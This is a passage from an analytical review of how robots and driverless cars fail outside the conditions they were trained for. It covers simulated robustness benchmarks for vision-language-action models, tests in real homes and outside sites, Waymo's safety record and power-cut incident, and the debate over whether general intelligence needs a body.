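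OpenAI then ran each policy ten times on the real hand, with a scramble that required 43 successful turns and flips. A policy trained with ranges chosen by people managed about two on average. The best policy trained with ranges that widened automatically managed about 27. It got at least halfway in six of the ten trials and finished in two. In these trials, sensors inside the cube measured the angles of its faces. When cameras had to supply the angles as well, the same policy got halfway in two trials and never finished.

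The comparison between the two ways of choosing ranges is good evidence that more varied practice narrows the sim-to-real gap, although ten trials give only a rough success rate. OpenAI also demonstrated the hand working in a rubber glove, with two fingers tied together, and while someone prodded it with a toy giraffe, but did not report success rates that would show how much each disturbance reduced performance.

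### Blind gymnasts

The same method has since produced humanoid robots that can dance and turn somersaults. Jim Fan, a robotics researcher at Nvidia, called such a machine a "blind gymnast" in a 2025 post. A typical controller learns to reproduce one recorded movement in simulation, with random variations in properties such as friction and weight. On the real robot, it senses the joint angles and the tilt of the body but not the surroundings. Fan said that a robot doing a side flip would hit a wall placed in front of it at full force.

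A kerb would cause similar trouble. The controller was trained on floors of varying slipperiness, but if every floor was flat, a landing surface 12 centimetres too high is outside the conditions it trained on. Training on random steps in simulation might enable it to recover by feel after touching the kerb, but it still could not move the start of the somersault back by a metre.

Fan's explanation for the contrast with household work resembles what the Sussex group found about vision. Engineers can solve the gymnast's problem entirely in simulation, because physics programs are good at simulating rigid bodies that push against the ground. A robot that cooks or cleans needs realistic images and contact with soft, sticky or wet objects, which are much harder to simulate. Fan's wall was a thought experiment, but nobody needs to run it to know the result if the controller receives no information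 about the wall. A demonstration of a perfect somersault on a clear stage is therefore very little evidence of how the robot would perform on an untidy stage.

### The LIBERO tasks and LIBERO-Plus

Experiments of the second design usually test robots that handle objects by sight. Many use LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm published in 2023. Most studies of vision-language-action models (VLAs) use 40 of its tasks, in four groups of ten. In one group the robot has to identify a bowl by its position, in another it has to put a named grocery item in a basket, a third varies the goal, and the fourth consists of longer jobs such as putting two moka pots on a stove. Developers typically fine-tune a VLA on about 50 demonstrations of each task and test it on the same tasks, with the same camera and small differences in the objects' positions, so a high score shows that the model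 works in the conditions it was trained in.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten VLAs under seven kinds of change. Moving the camera lowered success rates by 62 percentage points on average, and starting the arm in an unfamiliar pose lowered them by 60. Blur and other image noise lowered them by 40 points, changes of lighting or object layout by about 30 each, a reworded instruction by 25, and new textures on the walls or table by 23. The drops varied widely between models. With the camera moved, UniVLA's success rate fell from 95.2 to 4.3 per cent, while π₀-FAST's fell from 85.5 to 66.4 per cent.

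The camera's mounting explains some of the difference. The model OpenVLA-OFT uses a fixed camera and another on the robot's wrist, which moves with the hand and keeps its usual view of the object. With both cameras, it succeeded in 59.7 per cent of trials after the fixed camera was moved. A version trained without the wrist camera succeeded in 16.8 per cent. When Fei and colleagues replaced the fixed camera's pictures with black frames, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43 to 67 per cent of trials, but blacking out both cameras reduced the success rate to almost zero.

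Fei and colleagues also tested two changes of layout separately. Adding irrelevant objects made little difference to several models, but moving the target object caused a large drop in performance. This suggests that the models had partly learned to reach for a location rather than for the object. Similarly, Horswill's robot Polly stopped recognising a kitchen after someone moved the water bottles.

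The comparatively small loss from rewording was misleading. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, it did about as well as before on the grocery tasks, and only the longer jobs suffered badly. When they changed the instruction and the goal but left the scene alone, success fell nearly to zero because the models tended to carry out the original task. In one trial, a model told to pick up the butter picked up the alphabet soup. If the scene alone reveals the task, a policy can ignore the words in training without doing any worse. Its steady scores under rewording are then a sign of narrow learning rather than robustness.

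Fei and colleagues called their changes modest, but only some were. Others moved the camera to twice its normal distance or swung it up to 75 degrees around the scene. A policy that fails after such a move has a limited habitat, but the change is too large for the failure to count as brittleness.

### LIBERO-MOR and its baseline

Smaller, graded changes are therefore more informative. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran seven VLAs on the 40 tasks with 22 kinds of change at three strengths each. They matched every altered trial to an unaltered one with the same task and starting arrangement. The models succeeded in 79 to 97 per cent of unaltered trials, but in only 40 to 63 per cent on average over all the changes.

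Both groups tested a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained jointly on all four sets of tasks. Its success rate in unaltered conditions was 97.6 per cent in Fei and colleagues' tests and 92.5 per cent in Chen and colleagues'. The table shows the drop from those baselines.

| Study | Change | Size of change | Loss (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fei and colleagues | Starting pose of the arm | Joint angles altered by 0.1 to 0.5, presumably in radians | 67.0 |
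| | Camera position or direction | Up to double the distance, 15° to 75° around the scene, or a turn of 2° to 10° | 39.7 |
| | Object layout | Extra objects, or target moved | 24.4 |
| | Image noise | Five strengths of blur, fog or distortion | 21.3 |
| | Instruction | Longer or indirect wording | 14.0 |
| | Background | New wall or table textures | 14.0 |
| | Lighting | New colour, direction, highlights or shadows | 6.0 |
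| Chen and colleagues | Camera position and direction | Up to 5° and 1 cm | 34.0 |
| | | Up to 15° and 5 cm | 63.0 |
| | Part of the picture covered | 10 per cent | 51.0 |
| | | 40 per cent | 85.0 |
| | Delay in movement commands | 1 control step | 33.5 |
| | | 5 control steps | 78.0 |
| | Picture compression (JPEG) | Quality 90 | 22.5 |
| | | Quality 20 | 29.5 |
| | Irrelevant clauses in the instruction | 1 clause | 92.0 |
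| | | 3 clauses | 92.5 |

The results in the two halves of the table are not very consistent with each other. In one study, shifting the camera by at most 5 degrees and a centimetre lowered performance nearly as much as far larger movements did in the other. Compression at quality 90, which is barely visible, reduced it by 22.5 points.

π₀.₅, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, succeeded in 97 per cent of unaltered trials, but in only 74 to 76 per cent under the mildest versions of many changes, including compression, brightness and a little noise in the joint readings. It succeeded in 75.5 per cent of trials with one irrelevant object on the table, but in 93 per cent with five. Chen and colleagues suggest that small reversals may reflect chance or lucky effects on particular tasks, but with 200 trials at each strength, a rise of 17.5 points is too large to be due to chance.

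π₀.₅ scored much higher in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), succeeding in 93.5 to 96.2 per cent of trials with altered lighting, textures and noise from LIBERO-Plus. Part of the loss in LIBERO-MOR may therefore come from some difference in how the unaltered and altered trials ran, other than the intended changes. If the true baseline for π₀.₅ is about 75 per cent, its average of 62.7 per cent under all the changes is a loss of roughly 12 points, compared with the published 34.

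### Gradual losses and sudden ones

This problem has much less effect on comparisons between different strengths of the same change, which are the best available evidence on whether VLAs degrade gracefully. The models responded very differently to motion blur. As the blur grew from 5 to 9 to 15 pixels, π₀.₅'s success rate fell steadily from 65 to 34.5 to 0.5 per cent, while TBD-VLA's stayed at about 65 per cent. UniVLA was brittle, falling from 79 per cent in unaltered trials to 4 per cent at 5 pixels.

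A single model can also be robust to one change and fragile under another. Blur hardly affected TBD-VLA, but the model relies on proprioception, the robot's sense of its own joint positions. Its success rate was 68 per cent when those readings were missing 10 per cent of the time, 39.5 per cent when they were missing half the time, and 0.5 per cent when they were missing altogether. UniVLA's performance barely changed as more of the same readings were lost. All seven models got worse as the delay in their movement commands increased.

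OpenVLA-OFT's collapse after one irrelevant clause, the most abrupt failure in the table, is hard to reconcile with Fei and colleagues' finding that the model often ignores its instruction. Their rewordings, some of which added irrelevant context, lowered its performance only a little. Unusual wording may disrupt the network even if it makes no use of the words' meaning, but a fault in how the test presented the instruction would produce the same score. Chen and colleagues themselves list instruction formatting among the things to check.

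### Several changes at once

In a real kitchen, a new camera position usually comes with new light and a different table. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of changes and found that success rates were generally lower than they would be if the effects were independent. For example, if one change alone left a robot with 80 per cent of its normal success rate and another left it with 70 per cent, independent effects would together leave it with 56 per cent.

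*VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to 12 VLAs and 270 new scenes. Without any disturbance, the models first averaged 32.9 per cent success on new tasks built by the same rules as the LIBERO training tasks, and 7.2 per cent on tasks with new kinds of object, layout, instruction or structure. SimpleVLA-RL, with a published success rate of 99.1 per cent on LIBERO, scored 12.3 and 0.9 per cent. π₀.₅ did far better than the rest, at 64.1 and 45.5 per cent.

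The fall from 99.1 to 12.3 per cent is more relevant to brittleness because those tasks were new examples of a familiar kind. Failure on a new kind of task may only show that the model is specialised. The time limit probably lowered all the scores, since Xiao and colleagues allowed only 1.1 times the average number of steps people needed. A robot that hesitated and then succeeded could count as a failure.

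They then applied three combinations of disturbances and calculated how much of its undisturbed performance each model kept, with 100 meaning no loss. The average was 16.5 for random errors in the arm's movements combined with an altered starting state, 8.5 for a combination of four disturbances, and 2.9 for one of eight. Some models' rankings changed sharply from one combination to another. X-VLA scored 52.4 under the first, more than any other model, but 3.5 and 0.9 under the others, whereas π₀.₅ came first or second every time.

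These figures are close to a worst case. Xiao and colleagues chose values that did the most damage or best separated two reference models, then selected the combinations that most harmed both models without reducing both to zero. Eight independent disturbances that each left 85 per cent of performance would together leave about 27 per cent, so a low score when all eight are combined is unsurprising. Some single changes were nearly harmless. Under diffuse lighting, for instance, the two reference models averaged at least 91.7 at every setting.

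### How much of the weakness is curable

Li and colleagues tested whether VLAs fail when the camera is moved because they lack the necessary skill. If so, a small repair would not help much. They divided π₀.₅ into two parts. The visual encoder turns pictures into lists of numbers that represent what is where, a step they called spatial modelling. The rest of the network combines those numbers with the instruction and produces movements. They adjusted only the visual encoder and froze the rest.

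Their simplest repair rescales and shifts the encoder's output. If *F* is the list of numbers for one patch of a picture, the corrected list is

*F̂* = (1 + γ) ⊙ *F* + β

where ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. Suppose that, from the new viewpoint, one visual feature consistently comes out at half its usual strength. Setting γ to 1 for that feature doubles it again. The same γ and β apply to every patch of every picture, and each contains 2,048 numbers, so the repair adds only about 4,000 numbers to a model with billions.

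An adjustment with four thousand trainable parameters raised π₀.₅'s success rate at new camera viewpoints from 48.5 to 87.1 per cent. A larger adjustment inside the encoder, with 4.7 million parameters, reached 90.8 per cent, and adapting the network more broadly, with 467 million, reached 90.3. Four thousand parameters are far too few to teach a robot 40 tasks, so the network must have kept the ability to perform them when the camera moved. Its success rate fell largely because the encoder's output no longer matched the input that the rest of the network was trained to use.

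This result supports Brooks's view that the main difficulty is perception. But he and Edelman also blamed designers for choosing in advance what a machine would perceive. π₀.₅ learned its visual features, so even features that nobody chose by hand can evidently depend on a particular environment.

The repair needed one demonstration of each task from the new viewpoint, so if someone knocked the camera, the robot would still fail until it received those demonstrations.

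More varied training can prevent some failures. Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 successful runs with altered cameras, lighting, textures, image noise, instructions and extra objects. Its success rate with a moved camera rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent, but with a new starting pose it rose only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent. The new data contained no altered starting poses, because Fei and colleagues made it by replaying the movements of the original demonstrations in altered scenes, and a replayed movement goes wrong if the arm starts somewhere else. The training helped mostly with the kinds of change that the data covered. It covered camera changes closely, with training angles that differed from the test angles by only 5 degrees.

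Varied training alone did not always make controllers more robust. In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested π₀, the predecessor of π₀.₅, under 17 disturbances and found an average success rate of 62.6 per cent. After training with random disturbances of its inputs, a form of domain randomisation, the average was 61.8 per cent. The model succeeded much more often when its input images had dead pixels, but less often with distracting objects and adversarial instructions.

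Their own method, RobustVLA, trains the model to produce the same movement when a disturbance changes its input but not the task. It also looks for the small error in a demonstrated movement that most increases the model's training loss, and trains on that. To decide which input disturbance to practise next, it picks the one with the highest value of

*rᵢ* + α√(log *n* / *nᵢ*)

Here *rᵢ* is how much disturbance *i* currently increases the model's error, *nᵢ* is how often training has used it, *n* is the number of training steps so far, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The first term favours disturbances that still increase the error, and the second ensures that training returns to those it has rarely used. Training this way raised the average to 76.6 per cent, with almost no loss in undisturbed conditions. Without the selection rule, the average was 69.3 per cent.

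Disturbances to the robot's own movements remained difficult to handle. A constant error added to every movement reduced π₀'s success rate to 23 per cent, and RobustVLA raised it only to 42.3 per cent. Guo and colleagues attribute this to errors that compound once a policy encounters situations outside its demonstrations, as Ross and Bagnell's analysis predicts.

π₀ and RobustVLA were also tested on a real robot arm. With 25 demonstrations per task, both always succeeded in undisturbed conditions. On one task, picking up a bowl, π₀ succeeded in 37.5 per cent of disturbed trials and RobustVLA in 92.5 per cent. With 100 demonstrations of the same kind, π₀ improved to 65 per cent, still below RobustVLA's result with 25. The test was small, but it shows that RobustVLA's benefit is not confined to simulation.

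Xiao and colleagues reported the largest gains. They collected scenes in which all 12 models had failed completely, trained π₀.₅ on most of them and on altered versions, and tested it on the rest. Its success rate on undisturbed tasks rose by 72.4 points, and its robustness score under the combination of four disturbances rose by 31.8. Training on LIBERO-Plus data raised the robustness score by only 10.9 points. However, the two tests covered only six and eleven scenes, and the robustness training used the same combination of disturbances as the test. The experiment shows that π₀.₅ can learn to handle a known weakness, which is useful to engineers who know what to expect, but it provides little evidence of how the model would handle disturbances nobody had anticipated.

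### How far the results apply

All three benchmarks are based on LIBERO's simulated arm and tabletop tasks, so they are not fully independent. They also test models after fine-tuning on a narrow set of demonstrations. Developers first trained many of these models on data from various robots and cameras, and fine-tuning on one fixed viewpoint may have undone some of the benefit. A company that expected its robot's camera to move would presumably train the model on several viewpoints from the start.

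These experiments used models that outside researchers can download, and the best private systems are probably stronger. Among the open models, π₀ succeeded in 79 to 85 per cent of trials on LIBERO-Plus tasks with altered lighting, textures or image noise. Its successor π₀.₅, released about six months later, succeeded in 93.5 to 96.2 per cent on similar tests. Scores for a model from 2024 are therefore a poor guide to what robots can do in late 2026. However, even π₀.₅ succeeded in fewer than half of its trials from new viewpoints before Li and colleagues repaired it.

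The studies also differ on which changes do the most harm. Fei and colleagues name the camera and the starting pose, Guo and colleagues name errors in movement, and in LIBERO-MOR the worst change on average was covering part of the picture. No common scale relates camera rotation to blur, so each ranking depends partly on how strong the researchers made each change. Even changes with the same label can differ. Guo and colleagues found that π₀ failed completely when random errors in its movements reached 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. In LIBERO-MOR, π₀.₅ still succeeded in 68.5 per cent of trials with errors nominally the same size.

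One way to compare unlike changes would be to have people operate the simulated arm through the same altered cameras and with the same delays, but none of the three benchmarks includes this test. If people still succeeded with a tenth of the picture covered, a model's loss of 51 points under that condition would clearly indicate brittleness. If people failed as the model did with two fifths covered, that result would mainly show that the robot could no longer see what it needed.

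## Robots and driverless cars in places they were not prepared for

Robots in strangers' kitchens and driverless cars on city streets work in surroundings that nobody built for an experiment. Evidence from these places is harder to interpret than results from a simulated benchmark, where researchers choose which conditions change. In real use, many conditions change together, and a person is often ready to step in when the machine fails.

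### Cleaning unfamiliar homes

Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, tested Physical Intelligence's model π₀.₅ on wheeled, two-armed robots in three real homes that were not in its training data. They had trained it on about 400 hours of data from such robots in about 100 homes, together with far more data from other robots and from the web. In the new homes, a person gave a short instruction, such as "place the dishes in the sink", and the model generated the steps. The tasks were to put dishes in a sink, an item in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket. The researchers ran about ten trials of each task and reported consistent success in every home.

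Success here means the share of available points that the robot earned. For the dishes, it earned one point for picking up each of four items and another for placing it in the sink, so a robot that picked up all four and dropped them on the floor would score 50 per cent. Black and colleagues also left out trials they had cancelled because of robot faults or lack of time. That is reasonable when comparing models, but a household that bought the robot would count those trials as failures.

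Their best evidence comes from mock kitchens and bedrooms, where they could compare the model with a version trained on data from the test rooms themselves. They trained other versions on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, and gave each the same number of different examples so that only the variety of locations changed. Performance generally rose with the number of locations, and the version trained on 104 other locations did about as well as the one trained on the test rooms. Without the data from other robots and the web, even a version trained on the test rooms did much worse.

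Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) reports a narrower test in unfamiliar kitchens, in which the robot had to move one named object out of five. It succeeded 83 per cent of the time with familiar kinds of object and 94 per cent with unfamiliar kinds. The unfamiliar objects probably had the higher rate because their task was easier, since they only had to go into a drawer, while the familiar ones had to go into a drawer or a sink. When the company trained the model without data from stationary robots in other homes, the rates fell to 57 per cent for familiar kinds and 31 per cent for unfamiliar kinds. Varied training data therefore mattered more for the unfamiliar objects.

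The model still had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles. Its arm sometimes hid the spill it was supposed to wipe, and it could stray from its task and open and close the same drawer several times. It did far better in these homes than in the simulated tests with new camera viewpoints, perhaps because fine-tuning for those tests had narrowed the range of conditions it could handle.

A successor, π₀.₇, was tested on new tasks as well as in new rooms. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that when someone asked the robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it made a few false starts and then did only part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The company then used those instructions to train the part of the system that chooses the steps, and the robot could then do the job without coaching.

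It is uncertain how new the task was. After a long search, the company found two training episodes in which a robot closed an air fryer, and related data from another robot arm.

A laundry test compared π₀.₇ with human operators, a comparison the LIBERO benchmarks lacked. The model folded T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although its training data included no laundry folding with those arms. The Decoder, a technology news site, gives its success rate as 80 per cent. Expert operators, who had on average 375 hours of practice at controlling robots remotely, did about equally well on their first attempts with the same arms, so the failures are better evidence that the arms are difficult to use than that the model is brittle. Across the company's tests, π₀.₇ often succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on familiar tasks, and it still succeeded 60 to 80 per cent of the time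 on unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar combinations of task and robot.

### Outside tests at 124 sites

Physical Intelligence chose the homes, the tasks and the scoring for its tests. In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had much less control over what their robots would encounter. Between 17 September and 28 October 2026, paid operators ran 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites in Singapore, Malaysia and China, including homes, offices, libraries, food courts, parks and factories. An operator made up a task from whatever objects were at hand, and two systems attempted it one after the other on the same robot. The operator did not know which system was which. Five of the systems were VLAs, including π₀.₅, and three were general AI models with no special training for robots.

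No system succeeded in more than 13 per cent of its attempts in any of six categories of task, such as stacking or opening and closing things. Success averaged 30.7 per cent on tasks that operators rated from 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty, and 0.4 per cent on those rated 9 or 10.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested the VLAs after preparing them. For each of 20 other tasks, people guided a robot through 100 demonstrations at the test site. Each VLA trained on these demonstrations and then attempted the task 25 times. π₀.₅ succeeded 84 per cent of the time with a single research arm and 93.6 per cent with a two-armed robot. On the single arm it ranked first of the five VLAs, having ranked last without this preparation.

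The difference between 13 and 93.6 per cent cannot be due only to the unfamiliar surroundings, because the prepared robots did different tasks and started from different versions of the models. A direct test would have repeated the same task with the prepared robot in a neighbouring building. The results are better evidence about learning, because they show that a hundred demonstrations per task were often enough for a high success rate, though someone had to provide them on site.

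Some models also failed after preparation. For safety, operators stopped testing one VLA after a single attempt at a drawer and another after nine attempts at a microwave oven. Several of the researchers had helped build MolmoAct2, one of the competing models, but the first set of tests hid the models' identities, which limited any favouritism there. The company's newer π₀.₇ was not tested, so the scores may understate what the best systems could do by late 2026.

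### Laundry and parcels

Some robots trained by machine learning already do paid work. Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts by two customers, Weave and Ultra. Weave's robots fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, and Ultra's robots pack online orders in warehouses. Clothes and parcels vary far more than the parts on a car assembly line, so these jobs test the robots' flexibility.

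Both companies have people who step in remotely. Ultra's main demonstration is an unbroken video of a full shift at 96.4 per cent autonomy. If this is a share of time, as it is in Weave's figures, a person was in control for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. At that rate, one person could in principle look after many robots, provided they did not all need help at once. Ultra also uses the interventions as training data.

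Adding Weave's own data from the job to an early stage of training halved the number of interventions the robots needed per load of laundry and cut repeated missed grasps by 42 per cent. The laundromat was therefore gradually becoming one of the environments the robots were trained for. Physical Intelligence later built a product on the same idea. Since October 2026, customers in a trial programme have been able to fine-tune its models on data uploaded from their own robots.

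The two customers chose which results to publish. A single shift at 96.4 per cent shows that such a shift is possible, but a month's average across every site would be a much better guide to what a new customer could expect.

### Driverless cars in ordinary traffic

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven more than 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo calculates that they had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82 per cent. Those figures imply about 185 such crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers.

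Few other robots have a record this good or this large. The company compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas over the same period, which provides something like a control group, and it counts every crash regardless of fault. According to Quartz (2026), the research has been peer reviewed and the company reports its crashes to federal safety authorities, so the company has less freedom to pick favourable figures than one that publishes a video.

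The figure for the worst crashes is less certain. Up to the end of March 2026, Waymo counted 47 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than it would expect from human drivers, a reduction of 94 per cent. That is about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 50. With so few crashes, chance alone could put the true reduction anywhere between roughly 82 and 99 per cent.

All the miles in the record come from Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, with more than a third from Phoenix alone. None of these places has long, snowy winters, so the record provides almost no evidence about driving on snow. According to Quartz, the cars also keep to city roads that the company has mapped in advance. The company can withdraw its cars when conditions become too difficult, while the human figures include people who kept driving.

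### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost power and the traffic lights went out at major junctions. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask for confirmation before going ahead. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many asked for confirmation at about the same time that a backlog built up, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion. Police officers were already directing traffic at some junctions. Waymo suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and park,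 and brought them back to its depots in groups.

A fleet can be brittle in this way even if each car would degrade gracefully on its own. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive 5. If the number rises to 15, no car waits long. If it rises to 25, the backlog grows by 5 every minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait seven and a half minutes. Delays stay short until requests approach the limit and then grow for as long as the emergency lasts.

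Stanford CIS, an internet law and policy centre at Stanford University, pointed out that some stopped robotaxis were also blocking others. It added that helpers who deal with each car separately may struggle to clear such a jam, because the cars have to move in the right order.

Unlike Polly, the cars could detect when they needed help, but the power cut showed that requesting it works only when few cars need it at once. An ordinary problem, such as a badly parked lorry, affects one or two cars, while a power cut affects every car in the district, much as a faulty sonar would have affected all the layers of Brooks's robot Allen.

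Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was small. Its remedy was to send the cars information about power cuts so that they would cross dark junctions more decisively. This should help in the next power cut, but other emergencies would differ. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake. Within a minute, an earthquake could darken the traffic lights, damage the roads and cut the mobile connections to the helpers.

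That Saturday is difficult to weigh against the safety record, because a car that waits at a junction injures nobody and so hardly affects the crash statistics, even if it holds up a fire engine. On the other hand, stranded cars make news, while Waymo has reported driving more than 4 million miles a week, nearly all of which attract no attention. The figure of 7,000 crossings helps correct the impression left by the videos, but Waymo did not say how many cars became stuck or for how long, so nobody outside the company can calculate a failure rate.

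### Maps and remote helpers

The team that built Shakey fitted the rooms to the robot. Waymo cannot repaint a city, but a detailed map gives its cars some of the same help. The map records the lanes, kerbs and traffic lights, so a car can use its sensors mainly to detect whatever moves or has changed. Passengers can only order rides within the mapped area, so the service does not test whether the car could drive to a mountain village outside it.

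Remote helpers assist driverless taxis in situations the map does not cover. If a car reaches a junction its software cannot resolve, a person can look at the situation and confirm that it is safe to go. The car gets through a situation it was not built for, and the passenger may never notice. The success of a driverless taxi service therefore depends on both the cars and the people helping them, and does not show how well the cars would manage alone.

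It is hard to establish how much remote staff contribute. In *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, Brooks claims that they were helping the driverless cars in San Francisco "every couple of minutes". He gives no data, and the phrase could refer to each car or to the whole fleet. A car that needed help every two minutes would hardly be driverless, but if a fleet of 1,000 cars needed help once every two minutes, each car would need it about once in 33 hours. A company could show how much its staff contribute by publishing the number of requests per thousand miles and the share that the car could have resolved safely by itself.

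### The Roomba and its handle

The Roomba, a disc-shaped vacuum cleaner that Brooks's company iRobot introduced in 2002, uses the same arrangement on a small scale. It does one job, on indoor floors, and is too light and slow to do much damage. It also has a handle, and Brooks notes that when it gets into trouble, its owner picks it up and puts it down somewhere else.

The handle lets the owner free a stuck Roomba, which avoids a great deal of engineering. A robot that could free itself from every tangle of cables, fringed rug and low sofa would need far better perception and probably an arm. If a Roomba got stuck once in every ten runs and its owner needed half a minute to free it, the work would average three seconds per run, which most people would gladly accept for a clean floor. Many owners also pick up their cables first, adapting the room to the robot.

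The same failure rate would ruin a taxi service. A machine's usefulness outside the environment it was built for depends on how much harm a failure does and who is nearby to fix it, as well as on how often it fails. The Roomba succeeded commercially with a modest solution to brittleness. Its success is poor evidence that a robot meant to do every household job could succeed in the same way, because its owner might have to rescue it from a hot stove or a flight of stairs.

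### Humanoids and the full working day

Humanoid robots are supposed to go wherever people go, so their makers cannot easily restrict them to one kind of floor. The average price of a humanoid from Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, fell by 72 per cent between 2023 and 2025, to 166,400 yuan. But the research firm Counterpoint, cited in the Hindustan Times, found that more than 60 per cent of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, data collection or research rather than ordinary work.

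The article concludes that performing is in effect the only job these robots do at any scale. The figure does not quite show that, because it counts performers together with robots in laboratories and leaves up to 40 per cent for other uses. The share used for data collection may mean that the robots are not ready for work, but it also means that companies are trying to prepare them for it. AgiBot, a company in Shanghai, has built a 3,000-square-metre "data factory" with a mock convenience store, where people control robots remotely to produce training data.

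Nguyen and colleagues measured this more directly. They trained five vision-language-action models on 100 demonstrations of each of five jobs, such as hanging up keys and loading a washing machine, for a Unitree humanoid. No model completed any of the jobs in 25 attempts at each. On average, the models met between 13 and 23 per cent of the criteria for each job. The same models often did well with robot arms on fixed or wheeled mounts, although the jobs were different. The somersaults of "blind gymnasts" do not contradict these results.

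Videos of humanoids at work can mislead because, as the newsletter Second Thoughts points out, a company may show the one success in 100 attempts, arrange the scene to avoid difficulties, or edit out the slow parts. A robot that succeeds 5 per cent of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in 100 attempts. Public contests make it harder to show only the successes, but they still test short performances.

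A perfect score in a short test does not show that a robot can work reliably all day. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, π₀.₅ succeeded in 25 out of 25 attempts on each of several tasks with robot arms. A robot that fails one time in nine would still get a perfect score in about one such test in 20. If it then did the task 600 times a day, it would fail about 67 times. Even with a 99.9 per cent success rate, it would fail roughly every other day, and somebody would have to notice and fix the problem. Researchers usually do this between trials, by picking up a dropped cup or moving a box back, without counting it as part of the task.

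Long use also changes the robot. Dust settles on its cameras and gets into its joints, grease makes its fingers slip, and an accidental knock can turn a camera by a few degrees, which was enough to make some VLAs perform worse in simulation. A robot can therefore end up outside the conditions it was built for while staying in the same room. Its parts also wear out. Reflex, a Brooklyn company that makes a two-metre robot with arms and a wheeled base, wants its wires to survive at least 20 million bends. A wire that bends every five seconds for 16 hours a day would reach that number in a little under five years.

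Remote operators can help humanoids, as they help driverless taxis, but they have less time to do it. A car that can't handle a situation can usually brake or pull over and wait for help. *Second Thoughts* notes that a robot that suddenly freezes might topple mid-step, leave something on the stove, or trip the person it was helping.

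## Whether general intelligence needs a body

A robot's trouble with unfamiliar kitchens matters for artificial general intelligence only if general intelligence depends on perception and movement. Brooks and Edelman thought it did. If they were right, AI without a body will stay narrow however well it handles words and symbols, and the failures of robots are a warning about AI as a whole. Otherwise, robots could remain clumsy for years while software took over much of the cognitive work people do.

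### The argument in steps

Neither of them laid the argument out formally, but their writings contain all its parts:

1. Evolution spent most of its time on perception and movement, and reasoning came late (Brooks).
2. Reasoning is fairly simple for a creature that can already perceive and move, and it depends on those abilities (Brooks).
3. Symbols have no meaning for a system without a body (Brooks and, in a different form, Edelman).
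4. AI without a body will therefore stay narrow.

The evolutionary part of the argument rests on the timescales that Brooks compared. Hans Moravec, who programmed the Stanford Cart, reasoned similarly in 1988. He observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. His explanation was that the sensory and motor parts of the brain encode a billion years of experience, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so natural selection has had little time to improve it.

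Evolutionary time is only a rough measure of difficulty. A trait may appear late because nothing favoured it earlier, and some things that engineers find easy, such as a wheel on an axle, never evolved in large animals. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that Moravec's paradox describes which problems AI researchers find worth working on and does not predict which ones will be hard.

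Moravec's explanation also contains two ideas with conflicting implications for machines. He wrote that abstract thought is not intrinsically very difficult, which suggests that a machine might manage it directly. But he also wrote that human reasoning works only because much older sensory and motor knowledge supports it. This second idea, which Brooks's argument depends on, suggests that a machine without that knowledge would fail.

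The premise about symbols does not depend on evolution. A program that stores the statement "the cup is on the table" would run the same way if someone replaced "cup" and "table" with nonsense words. Only the program's users connect the word "cup" with real cups. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared this to trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more symbols. Brooks's answer, which he called the physical grounding hypothesis, was to connect a system to the world through sensors and motors. Edelman's complaint that programmers label an unlabelled world leads to the same remedy.

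Brooks recounts that in 1948 Alan Turing thought learning languages depended too much on sense organs and movement to be a practical project for a machine. Turing recommended games and code-breaking, which need little contact with the outside world. Language models have since learned dozens of languages, mainly from text, so Turing was wrong about what fluent use of a language requires. People still dispute whether the models understand what they write.

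### Landgrebe and Smith's impossibility argument

In *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2021) defend Brooks's standard, starting from his stated goal of robots that can move around in changing surroundings and sense them well enough to survive and reproduce. They conclude that nobody can build such a machine with existing mathematics, even at the level of an insect, and that human-level intelligence is therefore out of reach too.

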